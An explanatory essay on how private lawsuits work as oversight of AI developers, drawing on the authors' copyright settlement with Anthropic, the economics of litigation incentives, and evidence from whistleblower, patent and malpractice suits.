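# Private Lawsuits as Oversight of AI Developers

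## What private lawsuits are and what oversight requires

A private lawsuit is a civil case that a person, company or nonprofit, rather than a government, brings on its own behalf. Plaintiffs have sued AI developers over copyright, privacy and personal injury, mostly to win money. Any effect on how safely the developers work is a by-product and can be slight. In 2024 the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for downloading pirated books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a settlement that requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and destroy the pirated copies. The case did not require the plaintiffs to check whether Anthropic's models are safe. Some writers objected that money was not enough and asked for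 the deletion of models or for credit to sources in Claude's answers. The judge ruled that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement.

Private enforcement is the use of lawsuits by private parties to apply the law. A public enforcer is a government body, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, that investigates or sues. Some statutes leave enforcement to public bodies alone, while others contain a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties sue over violations. How much oversight private enforcement can provide depends a good deal on how lawsuits work, starting with how far most of them get.

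### The course of a suit

A civil suit in a US federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the wrong and the remedy it wants. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service. Before answering, it can file a motion to dismiss, which argues that the case should end even if the plaintiff's account of the facts is right. Two common grounds are that the law recognizes no such claim and that the plaintiff lacks standing because it has no injury of its own that the court can remedy.

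A suit that survives this motion normally moves into discovery, where each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. Much of the testimony comes from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness with no judge present. Journalists have no right to attend, and what the parties exchange does not automatically become part of the trial record. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, if no factual dispute remains and the law clearly favors one side. If the judge refuses, the case can go to a jury of six to twelve people, who decide whether the plaintiff's claims are more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the one used in criminal cases. The loser can then ask a higher court to review the case for legal error. Settlements approved by a judge can also be appealed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*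 (2026) reports several appeals against the approval in the authors' case.

Very few suits go all the way to trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990, 9,263 cases reached trial, or 4.3%, although the courts closed little more than half as many cases as they do now.

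In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) trained a language model on 11 million entries from court dockets to recognize how cases end, and found that the parties resolved about 57% of cases in full or in part. Many lawyers quote a settlement rate of 95%, but the paper traced that number to studies that subtracted trials from filings and called the remainder settlements, including every case a judge threw out. Even 57% may overstate the settlement rate, because it includes voluntary dismissals, and in some of those the plaintiff simply gave up.

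Job discrimination suits give a rough sense of how lawsuits end. Eisenberg reports the outcomes of 1,672 federal cases from 1988 to 2003. Judges dismissed 317 of them, and 833 settled early. Another 293 plaintiffs lost on summary judgment, 129 settled late, and 100 went to trial, where 32 won. Discrimination cases settle less often than most, so these proportions will not apply exactly to suits against AI developers. But the number of settlements matters for oversight, because a settlement usually leaves no finding about what the defendant did, and its terms often stay private.

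### Who pays for it

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Few individuals could afford to sue a large company on those terms, so many hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. Because the lawyer bears the financial risk, the lawyer has reason to turn away a case that would cost more to prove than it is likely to bring in, even if the conduct behind it was serious.

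A class action makes it practical to pursue claims too small to justify separate lawsuits. It resolves the similar claims of many people in one suit, with a few named plaintiffs representing the rest, most of whom take no part. The judge must first certify that the claims are alike enough to try together, and must later find any settlement fair, reasonable and adequate. Class members receive notice and, in suits for money, can usually opt out and keep their own right to sue. In the authors' case, the lawyers charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour, so a $3,000 claim would have paid for less than six hours of work even at the lowest rate. The lawyers worked more than 22,000 hours. Valid opt-out requests covered only 1,802 of the 482,460 books.

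Because class members rarely watch their lawyers closely, the judge also sets the lawyers' fee. Federal courts in the western states treat 25% of the fund as a benchmark. In the authors' case the lawyers asked for 12.5%, or $187.5 million, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused because that was almost seven times what their hours were worth at their usual rates.

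Money for private lawsuits also comes from other sources, with different motives. Some statutes make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers, which helps cases where the harm is real but the damages are small. Litigation funders pay the costs of a suit in return for a share of the proceeds, and they choose cases much as contingency lawyers do. Nonprofits with donor support can sue to change a defendant's conduct even when no money is at stake. Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011), in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*, attribute part of the surge in private suits after the late 1960s to fee-shifting statutes and nonprofits, but not to litigation funders. They also cite countries that introduced class actions without any way to finance them, which one scholar compared to "beautiful cars without engines".

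### What a court can order

Most plaintiffs ask for compensatory damages, which cover direct costs such as hospital bills and lost wages, as well as harms that are harder to price, such as pain and mental anguish. Where a loss is difficult to prove, some laws provide statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation that plaintiffs can recover without proving their actual loss. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work, and a federal law on unwanted calls and texts allows up to $1,500 per message. These sums add up quickly in a class action. One jury verdict under the calls and texts law came to $925 million before an appeals court sent the amount back for review.

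Punitive damages go beyond the plaintiff's loss to punish the defendant and deter others. Some statutes have a similar effect by letting plaintiffs recover three times their actual losses.

A court can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary injunction within days, without first hearing the other side. A permanent one can follow a trial. Injunctions are potentially the most direct remedy for oversight because they can require a developer to change a product. But the plaintiff has to request one, and it has to address the legal wrong in the case, so a court that finds a copyright violation has no grounds to order better safety testing.

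### The private attorney general

The term "private attorney general," for a private plaintiff who does the government's work, comes from *Associated Industries of New York State, Inc. v. Ickes*, a 1943 federal appeals case. An association acting for coal consumers challenged an official order that fixed minimum coal prices, and the government argued that the association had no standing. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned that Congress could authorize the Attorney General to sue an official who exceeded his powers, and could equally authorize private persons to do so, even if their only purpose was to defend the public interest. He called such persons "so to speak, private Attorney Generals." He also pointed to an older statute that let anyone sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims and keep half of the recovery.

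Frank's defendants were government officials, but lawyers have since extended the phrase to suits against companies. Burbank and colleagues find one of its best definitions in a 1983 opinion by Justice William Brennan. Brennan wrote that in most private disputes, the public has little reason to care if a plaintiff drops a claim because it is not worth the cost. Civil rights suits are different because Congress decided that the public has an interest in them beyond their value to the plaintiff. Many suits against AI developers rest on copyright or injury law and are closer to the ordinary disputes Brennan described. The plaintiff can decide whether to sue, settle or walk away without considering anyone else.

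Congress has relied on private plaintiffs to enforce the law more than is usual in other countries. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million suits enforcing federal laws over a decade, about 97% of them litigated by private parties. That figure somewhat overstates their role, since agencies also enforce the law outside court through inspections, licenses and warnings. Still, Xia, Zambrano and colleagues report around 300 private rights of action in federal law and between 3,500 and 10,000 in state law, depending on how one counts. European countries, by contrast, have relied almost entirely on public enforcement, according to Competition Policy International's *A View Across the Atlantic*, although the two systems are now converging.

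In explaining why the United States relies on private lawsuits, Burbank and colleagues give more weight to a long-standing distrust of big government and the taxes that pay for it, which kept federal agencies small and made private suits look cheap, than to any love of suing. They cite evidence that most Americans are reluctant to sue. Congress also had a political reason to favor private suits. When it expects a hostile president to neglect a law, it can put enforcement in private hands, and the arrangement will outlast the majority that passed it. The number of federal statutes offering plaintiffs legal fees or extra damages rose from ten in the 1960s to sixty in the 1970s. This theory fits Congress well, but Xia and colleagues found no such link between divided government and private enforcement in the states, where they suspect that weak public agencies and copying between legislatures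 matter more. Not every supporter of private suits wanted strong enforcement. Republican senators preferred private suits in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because they expected them to be less effective than an agency.

### Four tests of an overseer

This history does not show that private suits oversee anyone well. An effective overseer of AI developers, public or private, finds problems, makes them known, gives developers reason to prevent them, and covers the problems that matter most.

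Problems are hard to find from outside a company because much of the evidence is inside it, in test results, training data and staff messages. An overseer needs a way to obtain this material, preferably before anyone is hurt, and the expertise to recognize a dangerous result.

An overseer's findings must then reach people who can act on them, such as users, regulators and other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. Evidence that reaches only the opposing lawyers does not meet this requirement, even when it decides the case.

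Prevention depends on deterrence, which is how much more carefully firms act because they expect to be held liable. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 5% to 2%. If the firm expects to pay for every such harm, the safeguard saves it $15 million a year on average and is worth buying. If victims would sue successfully only one time in three, the saving falls to $5 million, and a firm that considers only its own costs won't buy the safeguard. Even if the payment is large, it has to depend on how careful the firm was, or the firm will treat it as a cost of doing business.

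Coverage is about which problems get an overseer's attention. An overseer could be excellent at catching pirated books and still miss a model that helps people build weapons. Private suits have particular difficulty with near misses, which are dangerous failures that happened to do little or no harm. In an example the Supreme Court has used, a reckless driver swerves near a woman on her way home, and she has no case for damages if she arrives safely. The federal rule on standing doesn't bind state courts, but someone still has to think a suit there is worth bringing.

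A lawsuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. A confidential settlement may frighten a company into fixing a product while other companies learn nothing from it, and a well-publicized complaint may alert the public but then fail in court.

Many people and institutions besides private plaintiffs also watch AI developers. State attorneys general can investigate and sue under consumer protection law, and Colorado's 2024 AI law gave its attorney general the power to write AI regulations. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices nationally, under a statute that Congress deliberately left without a private right of action. The European Union has an AI Act and regulators to apply it. Government institutes and independent researchers test models, though most have no power to punish anyone. Developers' own safety teams see far more than any outsider but answer to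 the company.

Some critics would leave oversight to public enforcers. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, would limit private suits to compensating people who have actually been injured. They argue that an attorney general can determine whether the developer, the business using the model or the end user caused an error, and can let a blameless firm correct the fault without a fine. A private lawyer who keeps the penalties has little reason for such restraint. Their argument about lawyers' motives is persuasive, but their proposal depends on public enforcers having the staff and the will to act. Burbank and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Kagan, a critic of American litigation, who warned that injustice would almost surely grow if the suits disappeared and nobody built up public agencies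 to replace them.

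## When a plaintiff's gain matches the public's gain

Someone deciding whether to sue weighs the likely award against the likely legal bill and ignores the effect on everyone else. They may therefore bring a suit that pays them but is a waste for the public, or not bring one that would serve the public. Miceli (2008), in *The Social versus Private Incentive to Sue*, credits the legal economist Steven Shavell with the first explicit comparison of the private and social value of lawsuits.

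Shavell (1981), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, imagines firms that can spend money to make an accident less likely, and victims who can sue after one happens. The harm is *h*, care costs *x*, and the chance of an accident is *p* without care and *q* with it. A suit costs the victim *a* and the firm *b*. A victim who is sure to be compensated in full sues whenever *h* is greater than *a*.

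For society the award drops out, because the victim gains what the firm loses. What remains are accident losses, spending on care, and legal costs. If suits make firms careful, they lower this total only when

(p − q)h > x + q(a + b)

The left side is the expected harm that care prevents. The right side is the cost of care plus both parties' legal costs, which arise only in accidents that care fails to prevent. The victim considers only h and a.

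Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, traces the mismatch to two externalities, or effects on other people, that the plaintiff ignores when deciding whether to sue. The first is the legal costs that a suit imposes on others, and ignoring them tends to produce too many suits. The second is deterrence. Each suit slightly strengthens firms' belief that harming people will get them sued, which protects strangers who pay the plaintiff nothing. Ignoring this benefit tends to produce too few suits, and the two effects need not cancel out.

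### Too many suits, and too few

In the two cases here, the victim is certain to win, suing costs $3,000, and defending costs $2,000. The cases and figures come from *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), except that in the first case the firm can do a little to prevent the accident, while in Shavell's version it can do nothing.

Suppose an accident that would do $10,000 of harm has a 10% chance of happening, and spending $200 on care would lower the chance only to 9%. Each accident would cost the firm $12,000, counting the award and its own lawyers, so care would save it $120 on average, and the firm doesn't take it. Victims sue anyway, because each can spend $3,000 on a suit and recover $10,000. Their suits add $500 in expected legal costs to the $1,000 in expected harm without making anyone safer. The suits do compensate victims, but Shavell argues in *The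 Level of Litigation* that insurance could do so far more cheaply.

Suits can also be wasteful even when they make firms more careful. In one of Shavell's original examples, an accident does $1,000 of harm, $50 of care cuts its chance from 20% to 10%, and each side's lawyers cost $300. Because victims would sue, the firm spends the $50, which prevents $100 of expected harm. But the remaining accidents bring $60 in expected legal costs. Care, expected harm and expected legal costs then total $210, against $200 if nobody could sue.

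Suppose legal costs are at their original level, an accident does only $1,000 of harm, and $10 of care lowers its chance from 10% to 1%. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000. The firm knows this and saves its $10, which leaves an expected loss of $100. If victims did sue, the firm would take care, and the expected total would fall to $70, which is $10 for care plus a 1% chance of $6,000 in harm and legal costs. Spending $5,000 on a lawsuit over $1,000 is worthwhile here because the threat of a lawsuit prevents nine accidents in ten.

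A class action can make the $1,000 case worth bringing. Suppose a single fault costs 500 customers $1,000 each, and one suit for all of them costs $100,000 to bring and another $100,000 to defend. A lawyer working for a quarter of the $500,000 recovery would receive $125,000, enough to cover the cost of bringing the suit, and would take the case. Expecting this, the firm spends its $10 per customer on care. The expected total cost is then $24 per customer, compared with $100 if nobody sues and $70 if everyone sues separately.

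Shavell mentions class actions as one of society's answers to a shortage of suits, but they encourage wasteful suits as well as useful ones. Pooling claims makes it worthwhile to sue over small losses even when no affordable precaution would have prevented them, and the public is better off if nobody sues over those losses. Making the loser pay both sides' lawyers has the same weakness. It would lead victims to sue in the $1,000 case, but it would also make suing more attractive in the $10,000 case, where suits achieve nothing.

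Shavell concludes that no general tax, subsidy or fee rule will produce the right number of suits unless it depends on how much harm the suits prevent. To set such a rule, a government would have to know what precautions cost and how well they work. Shavell doubts that judges could work this out case by case, and thinks legislatures have a better chance with whole categories of suits. Even that seems optimistic for a new technology, since developers may not know how well a given safeguard works.

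### How large the award should be

An award equal to the victim's loss leaves firms a little too careless even when every victim sues. In the $10,000 case, an accident that leads to a suit costs society $15,000, but the firm pays only $12,000. Shavell would have the firm pay for the harm, the victim's legal costs and the court's costs.

The shortfall is much larger when firms often escape liability altogether. Victims may never learn what hurt them, or may be unable to prove it. The standard economic answer is to set the award at the harm divided by the chance that the firm will have to pay. If the firm pays one time in four, the award should be four times the harm, so that on average the firm pays for all the harm it does. The $10 million safeguard in the previous section was not worth buying for a firm that expected to pay for only one in three $500 million harms. An award of $1.5 billion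 would bring the expected saving back to $15 million a year, and the firm would buy the safeguard.

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, instead requires intentional or morally reprehensible conduct. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for this requirement. On the economic view, a firm should pay punitive damages for ordinary carelessness that is hard to trace but may not need to for outrageous conduct in full public view, a result juries would probably find hard to accept.

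The rule is only approximate. A court would have to estimate how often similar harms go unpunished without having seen the unpunished cases. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) also shows that simple division can give the wrong answer when better behavior lowers the chance of punishment. A careful firm then has fewer accidents and is less likely to pay for each one, so the full multiple may push it to spend too much on care.

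Another difficulty is that the firm's chance of paying depends on the size of the award. In the $1,000 case, suppose one victim in four sues regardless of cost, perhaps because a relative is a lawyer. The rule then calls for an award of $4,000. But that award makes a $3,000 suit worth filing for the other three victims too, so the firm pays four times the harm after every accident.

### Paying people to enforce the law

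Economists argued over a general version of this problem in the 1970s. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed handing much of law enforcement to private people and firms, who would investigate violations, prosecute them, and keep the fine. An enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs. According to Klerman, who tests such theories against English history, their main argument was about bribery. A salaried inspector gains nothing from a $1 million fine and might take $50,000 to ignore the violation, while an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept less.

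Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, objected that private parties would enforce the law too much. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so a sensible government catches few and fines them heavily. Catching one violator in ten and charging $10,000 deters about as well as catching all of them and charging $1,000, at a fraction of the cost. A public agency can do this with a small staff. But when private enforcers can collect the $10,000, more of them enter the business until the profit is gone. The chance of being caught rises, and society pays for detection that the high fine was meant to make unnecessary.

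One fix is to let the person suing keep only part of the payment and send the rest to the state, but Landes and Posner point out that both sides then gain from a private deal. If a firm owes $4,000 and the person suing may keep only $1,000, a secret payment of $2,000 leaves both better off. Shavell answers that courts can refuse to enforce secret settlements, so the same victim could still sue a firm that had paid for silence.

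Landes and Posner also noticed that an enforcer who sees a crime coming can wait for it to be completed, since a completed crime carries a heavier fine than an attempt. They thought competition would limit this, because somebody else might catch the offender first. Waiting is still a serious worry in the oversight of dangerous technology, because a person who earns money only from completed harms has little reason to report a near miss.

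Their theorem compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and they admit that real agencies may do worse. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that public enforcers, too, seek large awards for selfish reasons, especially where the agency keeps some of the money, but also because the amount recovered is an easy way to show success. Agencies with too many cases may instead seek too little. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee on the Rise Fall and Future*, Coffee complains that public bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, often settle everything by a standard formula that deters little.

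Polinsky's *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979) showed that private enforcers do too little when violations cause great harm. They have to cover their costs out of fines, and successful deterrence leaves few violators to fine. The fine can't rise without limit to make up for this, because nobody can collect more than the violator owns. Polinsky disagreed with both Becker and Stigler, who thought competing private enforcers could match the best public agency, and Landes and Posner, who thought private enforcers would always do more than that agency.

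In one of Polinsky's examples, catching every violator would cost a quarter of society's income, the fine takes everything a violator has, and people's gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between zero and their entire wealth. Competing private enforcers expand until they catch three violators in four, because beyond that point the fines don't cover the cost of catching more. A public agency with the same costs would catch a larger share if a violation did more harm than the violator's entire wealth, and for severe enough harm it would aim to catch everyone. Nobody would then break the rule, so there would be no fines to collect. Taxes could still fund the agency, but a private business couldn't operate without that revenue. For somewhat smaller harms, the same example produces too much private enforcement, as Landes and Posner predicted.

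Paying competing enforcers more than the fine would in principle close the gap, but it would also tempt them to invent violations. If a single firm controlled all enforcement, even a very large bounty could fail, because the firm would never choose to deter all the violations that provide its income.

These models describe bounty hunters who can pursue any violator, but most private claims belong to the victims. Landes and Posner thought this would reduce the duplicated effort but not end overenforcement. They also wrote, however, that the antitrust class action of their day had the essential features of Becker and Stigler's scheme. In a class action, the lawyer often decides whether to enforce the law, rather than the victims.

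### Lawyers and the people they represent

Coffee (1987), in *Rethinking the Class Action*, treats the class action lawyer as an independent entrepreneur who often prepares the suit before finding a client. The class members could seldom judge the lawyer's decisions even if they tried. The plainest result is what Coffee calls a "sweetheart" settlement, in which the lawyer accepts a low payment for the class in return for a high fee. Coffee expects these settlements most among specialists who meet in case after case and trust one another. They are less likely when a hundred lawyers who are strangers share a case, since one of them will probably object.

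No method of paying the lawyer removes the conflict. Suppose a defendant offers $1 million, and another year of work costing the lawyer $200,000 would raise the expected recovery to $1.5 million. With a 25% fee, the lawyer would receive only $125,000 more for that year, so the lawyer settles, although the class would have gained $375,000. Payment by the hour, which had become the dominant method in federal courts when Coffee wrote, rewards delay. It also rewards a low settlement just before trial, when the lawyer has already put in the hours and has little to gain from risking a loss. A judge can check a fee calculated by one method against the other, as the court did in the authors' case against Anthropic, but Coffee doubts that judges have much incentive to scrutinize a settlement that clears a large case from their calendar.

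The two sides also have unequal financial incentives. A defendant facing a $1 million loss would rationally spend up to $999,999 to avoid it, while the opposing lawyer, who expects a fee of at most $300,000, will not spend more than that. In the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that veterans blamed for their illnesses, the defendants spent about $75 million, while the plaintiffs struggled to raise $1.25 million. Companies can exploit this imbalance by making each stage of a case more expensive.

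Early in a case, the plaintiff sometimes has the advantage, because demanding documents costs less than finding and reviewing them. If $10,000 of work by the plaintiff's lawyer forces the defendant to spend $100,000 to end the case, even a hopeless claim has some settlement value. A firm that pays to end hopeless claims learns nothing about safety from them, because it would have faced the same claims however careful it had been.

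Some of these conflicts matter less for oversight than they do to the clients. A company that pays $1 million has the same reason to be careful whether the lawyers keep a tenth of the money or half. Sweetheart settlements do more damage because the company itself pays less, and so do settlements built on promises of uncertain value. Coffee noted that companies often ended securities and shareholder suits with revised disclosures or changed procedures, and predicted that defendants in mass injury cases would similarly offer highly visible assistance in place of a much larger sum.

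### What settlement leaves out

Even with a perfectly loyal lawyer, the parties may settle on terms that suit only them. In Shavell's account, a plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $20,000 on a trial will accept anything above $50,000. A defendant who puts the chance at 50% and would spend $25,000 on a trial will pay up to $75,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial. More generally, a settlement is possible unless the plaintiff's estimate of the judgment exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs.

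Secrecy can widen this range. A firm with a defective product may pay extra to keep the defect out of open court, and Shavell observes that the victim may not much care whether the facts come out. Disclosure would let other customers protect themselves, and the resulting loss of business would also penalize the firm. If the firm in the example would pay another $40,000 for silence, the plaintiff can hold out for as much as $115,000, and the settlement keeps the information from the public.

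Trials also produce rulings that guide people outside the case. Shavell thinks this seldom matters much overall, because courts need only a few cases to develop the law. That is plausible for car accidents, where the law is old, but less convincing where judges have barely begun to decide how existing law applies, because one early settlement can delay an answer that many other people need.

But parties sometimes go to trial when settling would be better for society, because they don't pay for the judge or the jurors' time and they misjudge each other's cases. Settlement can also make lawsuits worthwhile when they would otherwise be wasteful. In one of Miceli's examples, legal costs outweigh the benefits of deterrence if every suit goes to trial. If the parties can settle, the firm spends slightly less on care, $1.13 instead of $1.15, but the savings on trials make allowing suits better than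 banning them. By contrast, *A Note on the Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive* (Spier 1997) constructs a case with too much settlement, in which firms pay only if they were careless and victims can't observe how careful the firms were.

### Where self-interested suits do useful work

Lawsuits prevent the most harm when a firm could take a cheap precaution but has no other reason to. Shavell suspects that product injury suits often add little deterrence, because a firm that hurts its customers loses them anyway. This argument doesn't apply to people who buy nothing from the firm. If a developer copies an author's book for training and she isn't a customer, she has no business to withdraw, so deterrence depends more on the threat of a suit.

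Courts' ability to tell a careful firm from a careless one also matters. Shavell's examples use strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts applied that rule perfectly, the threat of liability would be enough to make firms take care, and there would be no legal costs because victims would have no case. But courts make mistakes, and having to prove carelessness makes each trial more expensive. The rule is likely to work worst where nobody has settled what reasonable care is, as is the case for many AI developers.

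Victims must be able to trace their losses to the firm at a price they or their lawyers can afford. Shavell gives the example of a factory whose pollution may cause cancer. The first plaintiff has to pay for proof that every later plaintiff can use, so the first suit may never begin, even though it would be the most valuable. A class action or a donor-funded nonprofit can spread the expense if somebody knows there is a harm to investigate and the firm can afford to pay damages.

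The right amount of private enforcement depends on what public agencies are doing. Rosenberg and Sullivan (2018), writing about antitrust law, argue that firms respond to the sum of all the penalties they expect, so public and private enforcement need to be judged together. They see class actions as a hedge against agency failures such as chronic underfunding, but find that the system has no equivalent check on excessive private enforcement. A class action can make a developer pay twice if a regulator has already fined it for the full harm from the same conduct, but may be the only penalty the developer faces if the regulator has no staff to open a case.

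## What private enforcement has achieved in other fields

Private plaintiffs have sued over fraud, patents, medical mistakes and dangerous products for much longer than they have sued AI developers, so there is some evidence of what their suits achieve. Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because it consists of frauds and injuries that never happened. Most studies count something easier, such as money recovered or patents filed, and only the studies of hospitals come close to measuring harm.

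### Whistleblowers and fraud on the government

In 1986 Congress greatly strengthened the False Claims Act, the old statute that Judge Frank cited in 1943. Anyone who knows that a company has cheated a federal program can bring a qui tam suit, which is a suit in the government's name. The company owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a successful whistleblower typically keeps 15% to 30% of the recovery. Whistleblowers don't need to have been injured themselves, because the claim belongs to the government. They file in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and then either takes over the case or lets the whistleblower pursue it alone.

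Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, the most in its history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, exceeding the previous record of 980, and the government opened 401 investigations. The department also uses the Act against contractors who knowingly break cybersecurity requirements. Although the Act concerns money, it can therefore enforce a company's safety promises, at least those made to the government.

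The record total overstates the money collected so far. The TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, notes in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the total includes judgments still on appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* credits $2.29 billion to suits that the department had declined to join. These include the Janssen suit, so about 70% of that sum depends on a single appeal. It is also unclear how much fraud the Act prevents, since recoveries can rise either because enforcement has improved or because there is more fraud.

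*Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) examines more than 4,000 of these whistleblower suits from 1986 to 2011. People who sued repeatedly won less often than people who sued once, but they recovered much more when they won. A high failure rate among professional whistleblowers may therefore mean that they take on bigger and harder cases, and does not prove that they file worthless ones. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) highlights another result from the same research. Companies that sued their competitors often succeeded but won small awards, perhaps because the fraud claim was only one part of a wider business dispute. A competitor may understand an industry's frauds well and still care more about hurting a rival than about recovering everything the government lost.

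Suits that the Justice Department joins succeed far more often than suits it declines. This could be because the department picks strong cases, or because its involvement pressures companies to settle regardless of merit. Engstrom later studied the department's decisions about which suits to join and mostly rejected the claim that they were partisan or unrelated to merit, so the department does seem somewhat able to tell good suits from bad ones. But its decisions also depended on its staff's workload and on who the defendant was. According to Stanford Law School, the department was less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies and leading defense contractors. Engstrom also questioned judges' habit of treating the department's decisions as judgments on the merits.

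Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers would face the same weakness, since an agency might be most reluctant to take on the largest developers. Letting the whistleblower continue the case alone would partly address this and require little from the agency, but the whistleblower would then have to find a lawyer willing to finance a long fight against a rich company.

### Companies that buy patents in order to sue

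A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention. Some companies collect patents without making anything, and make their money from license fees and lawsuits. Their defenders say they help small inventors who could never afford to sue a large company that copied their inventions. Critics call these companies patent trolls and say they sue whoever can pay.

In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) studied whom companies that made no products chose to sue for patent infringement, because they could not see whether a defendant had really infringed. They matched suits from 2005 to 2015 with the financial records of US public companies. By the end of that period, these plaintiffs were suing about one public company in nine each year.

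A rise of one standard deviation in a company's cash roughly doubled its chance of being sued by these plaintiffs, although spare cash should make little difference if they were policing infringement. Cash from unrelated businesses mattered almost as much as cash from the business accused of infringing. In the paper's illustration, a company that earns all its money from lumber could expect a suit over its unprofitable information technology division. Companies already busy with other lawsuits were about 19% more likely to become targets, and so were companies with smaller legal teams.

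Large firms that accumulate patents chose defendants by how much cash they had, but small inventors did not, and neither did manufacturers such as IBM and Intel when they sued over patents. Cash was not a significant factor in contract, labor, environmental, securities or injury suits either. Most private plaintiffs do not seem to choose defendants this way, so the patent evidence is a limited argument against private enforcement in general.

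Some of the patents were also poor. One plaintiff sued many online dating companies over a patent on computerized matchmaking that the judge said contained "no inventive idea."

Cohen and colleagues measured the suits' effect on research by comparing companies that lost or settled with companies that won or had the case dismissed. Research spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before the suits. Afterwards, the companies that lost or settled spent roughly 20% less on research than the others. Suits between manufacturers produced no such fall, although that comparison rests on only about 200 observations.

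The companies that paid may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. For example, a firm with few new ideas might settle quickly and cut its research budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also could not measure how much copying the threat of a suit prevents, but they cite an estimate that only five cents of every dollar paid to these plaintiffs reaches inventors. The unmeasured benefit would have to be very large to make up for that.

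The imbalance that Coffee described is extreme in the patent suits. A plaintiff that makes no products has few documents to hand over in discovery, while the defendant may have to explain how an entire product works. Most cases settle before discovery is well under way, so the public learns almost nothing from them. A company also can't do much to avoid being sued, because many software patents have unclear boundaries and a plaintiff that picks defendants for their cash will sue careful and careless companies alike.

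### Hospitals and medical implants

Malpractice suits offer a more direct test of deterrence because many states have capped what juries can award for pain and suffering. If the threat of a suit makes hospitals careful, patients should become less safe after a cap. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. It measured safety by how often hospital records showed largely avoidable events, such as a surgical tool left inside a patient or an infection from a catheter.

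Safety gradually worsened in the five states relative to the others. The decline included errors that seldom lead to lawsuits, which suggests that hospitals had relaxed their safety efforts generally. This is encouraging for private enforcement because it means a suit over one kind of mistake can improve care of other kinds. The gradual decline is plausible because hospitals take time to change their staffing and training.

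Five states is a small sample, though, and *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* by Frakes and Jena (2016) found no decline in quality after caps. It did find signs of improvement where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. On this evidence, the standard courts apply to doctors matters more than the amount juries can award. Neither paper supports the view that malpractice law has no effect on care, but the effect of large awards remains in dispute.

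Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Vitek, a small company, used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont instead. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon, but DuPont spent tens of millions of dollars on the lawsuits, almost all of which it won. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers in the same years, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

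Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting of the polymers showed no significant change, so the damage fell mainly on the companies that depended on the suppliers. Patent counts don't show whether the lost implants would have helped patients or injured them. Still, the shortage led Congress to pass a law in 1998 that shielded material suppliers from most such suits.

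Liability can sometimes encourage innovation. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited malpractice liability, especially in fields where doctors faced the most claims. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have more reason to buy safer devices. The implant suits had the opposite effect because they targeted DuPont, a supplier that earned almost nothing from the implants and had no say in their design. An AI developer that sells its model to hundreds of app makers is in a somewhat similar position, but it has much more influence over what the apps do than DuPont had over jaw implants.

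### Whether product suits are worth their cost

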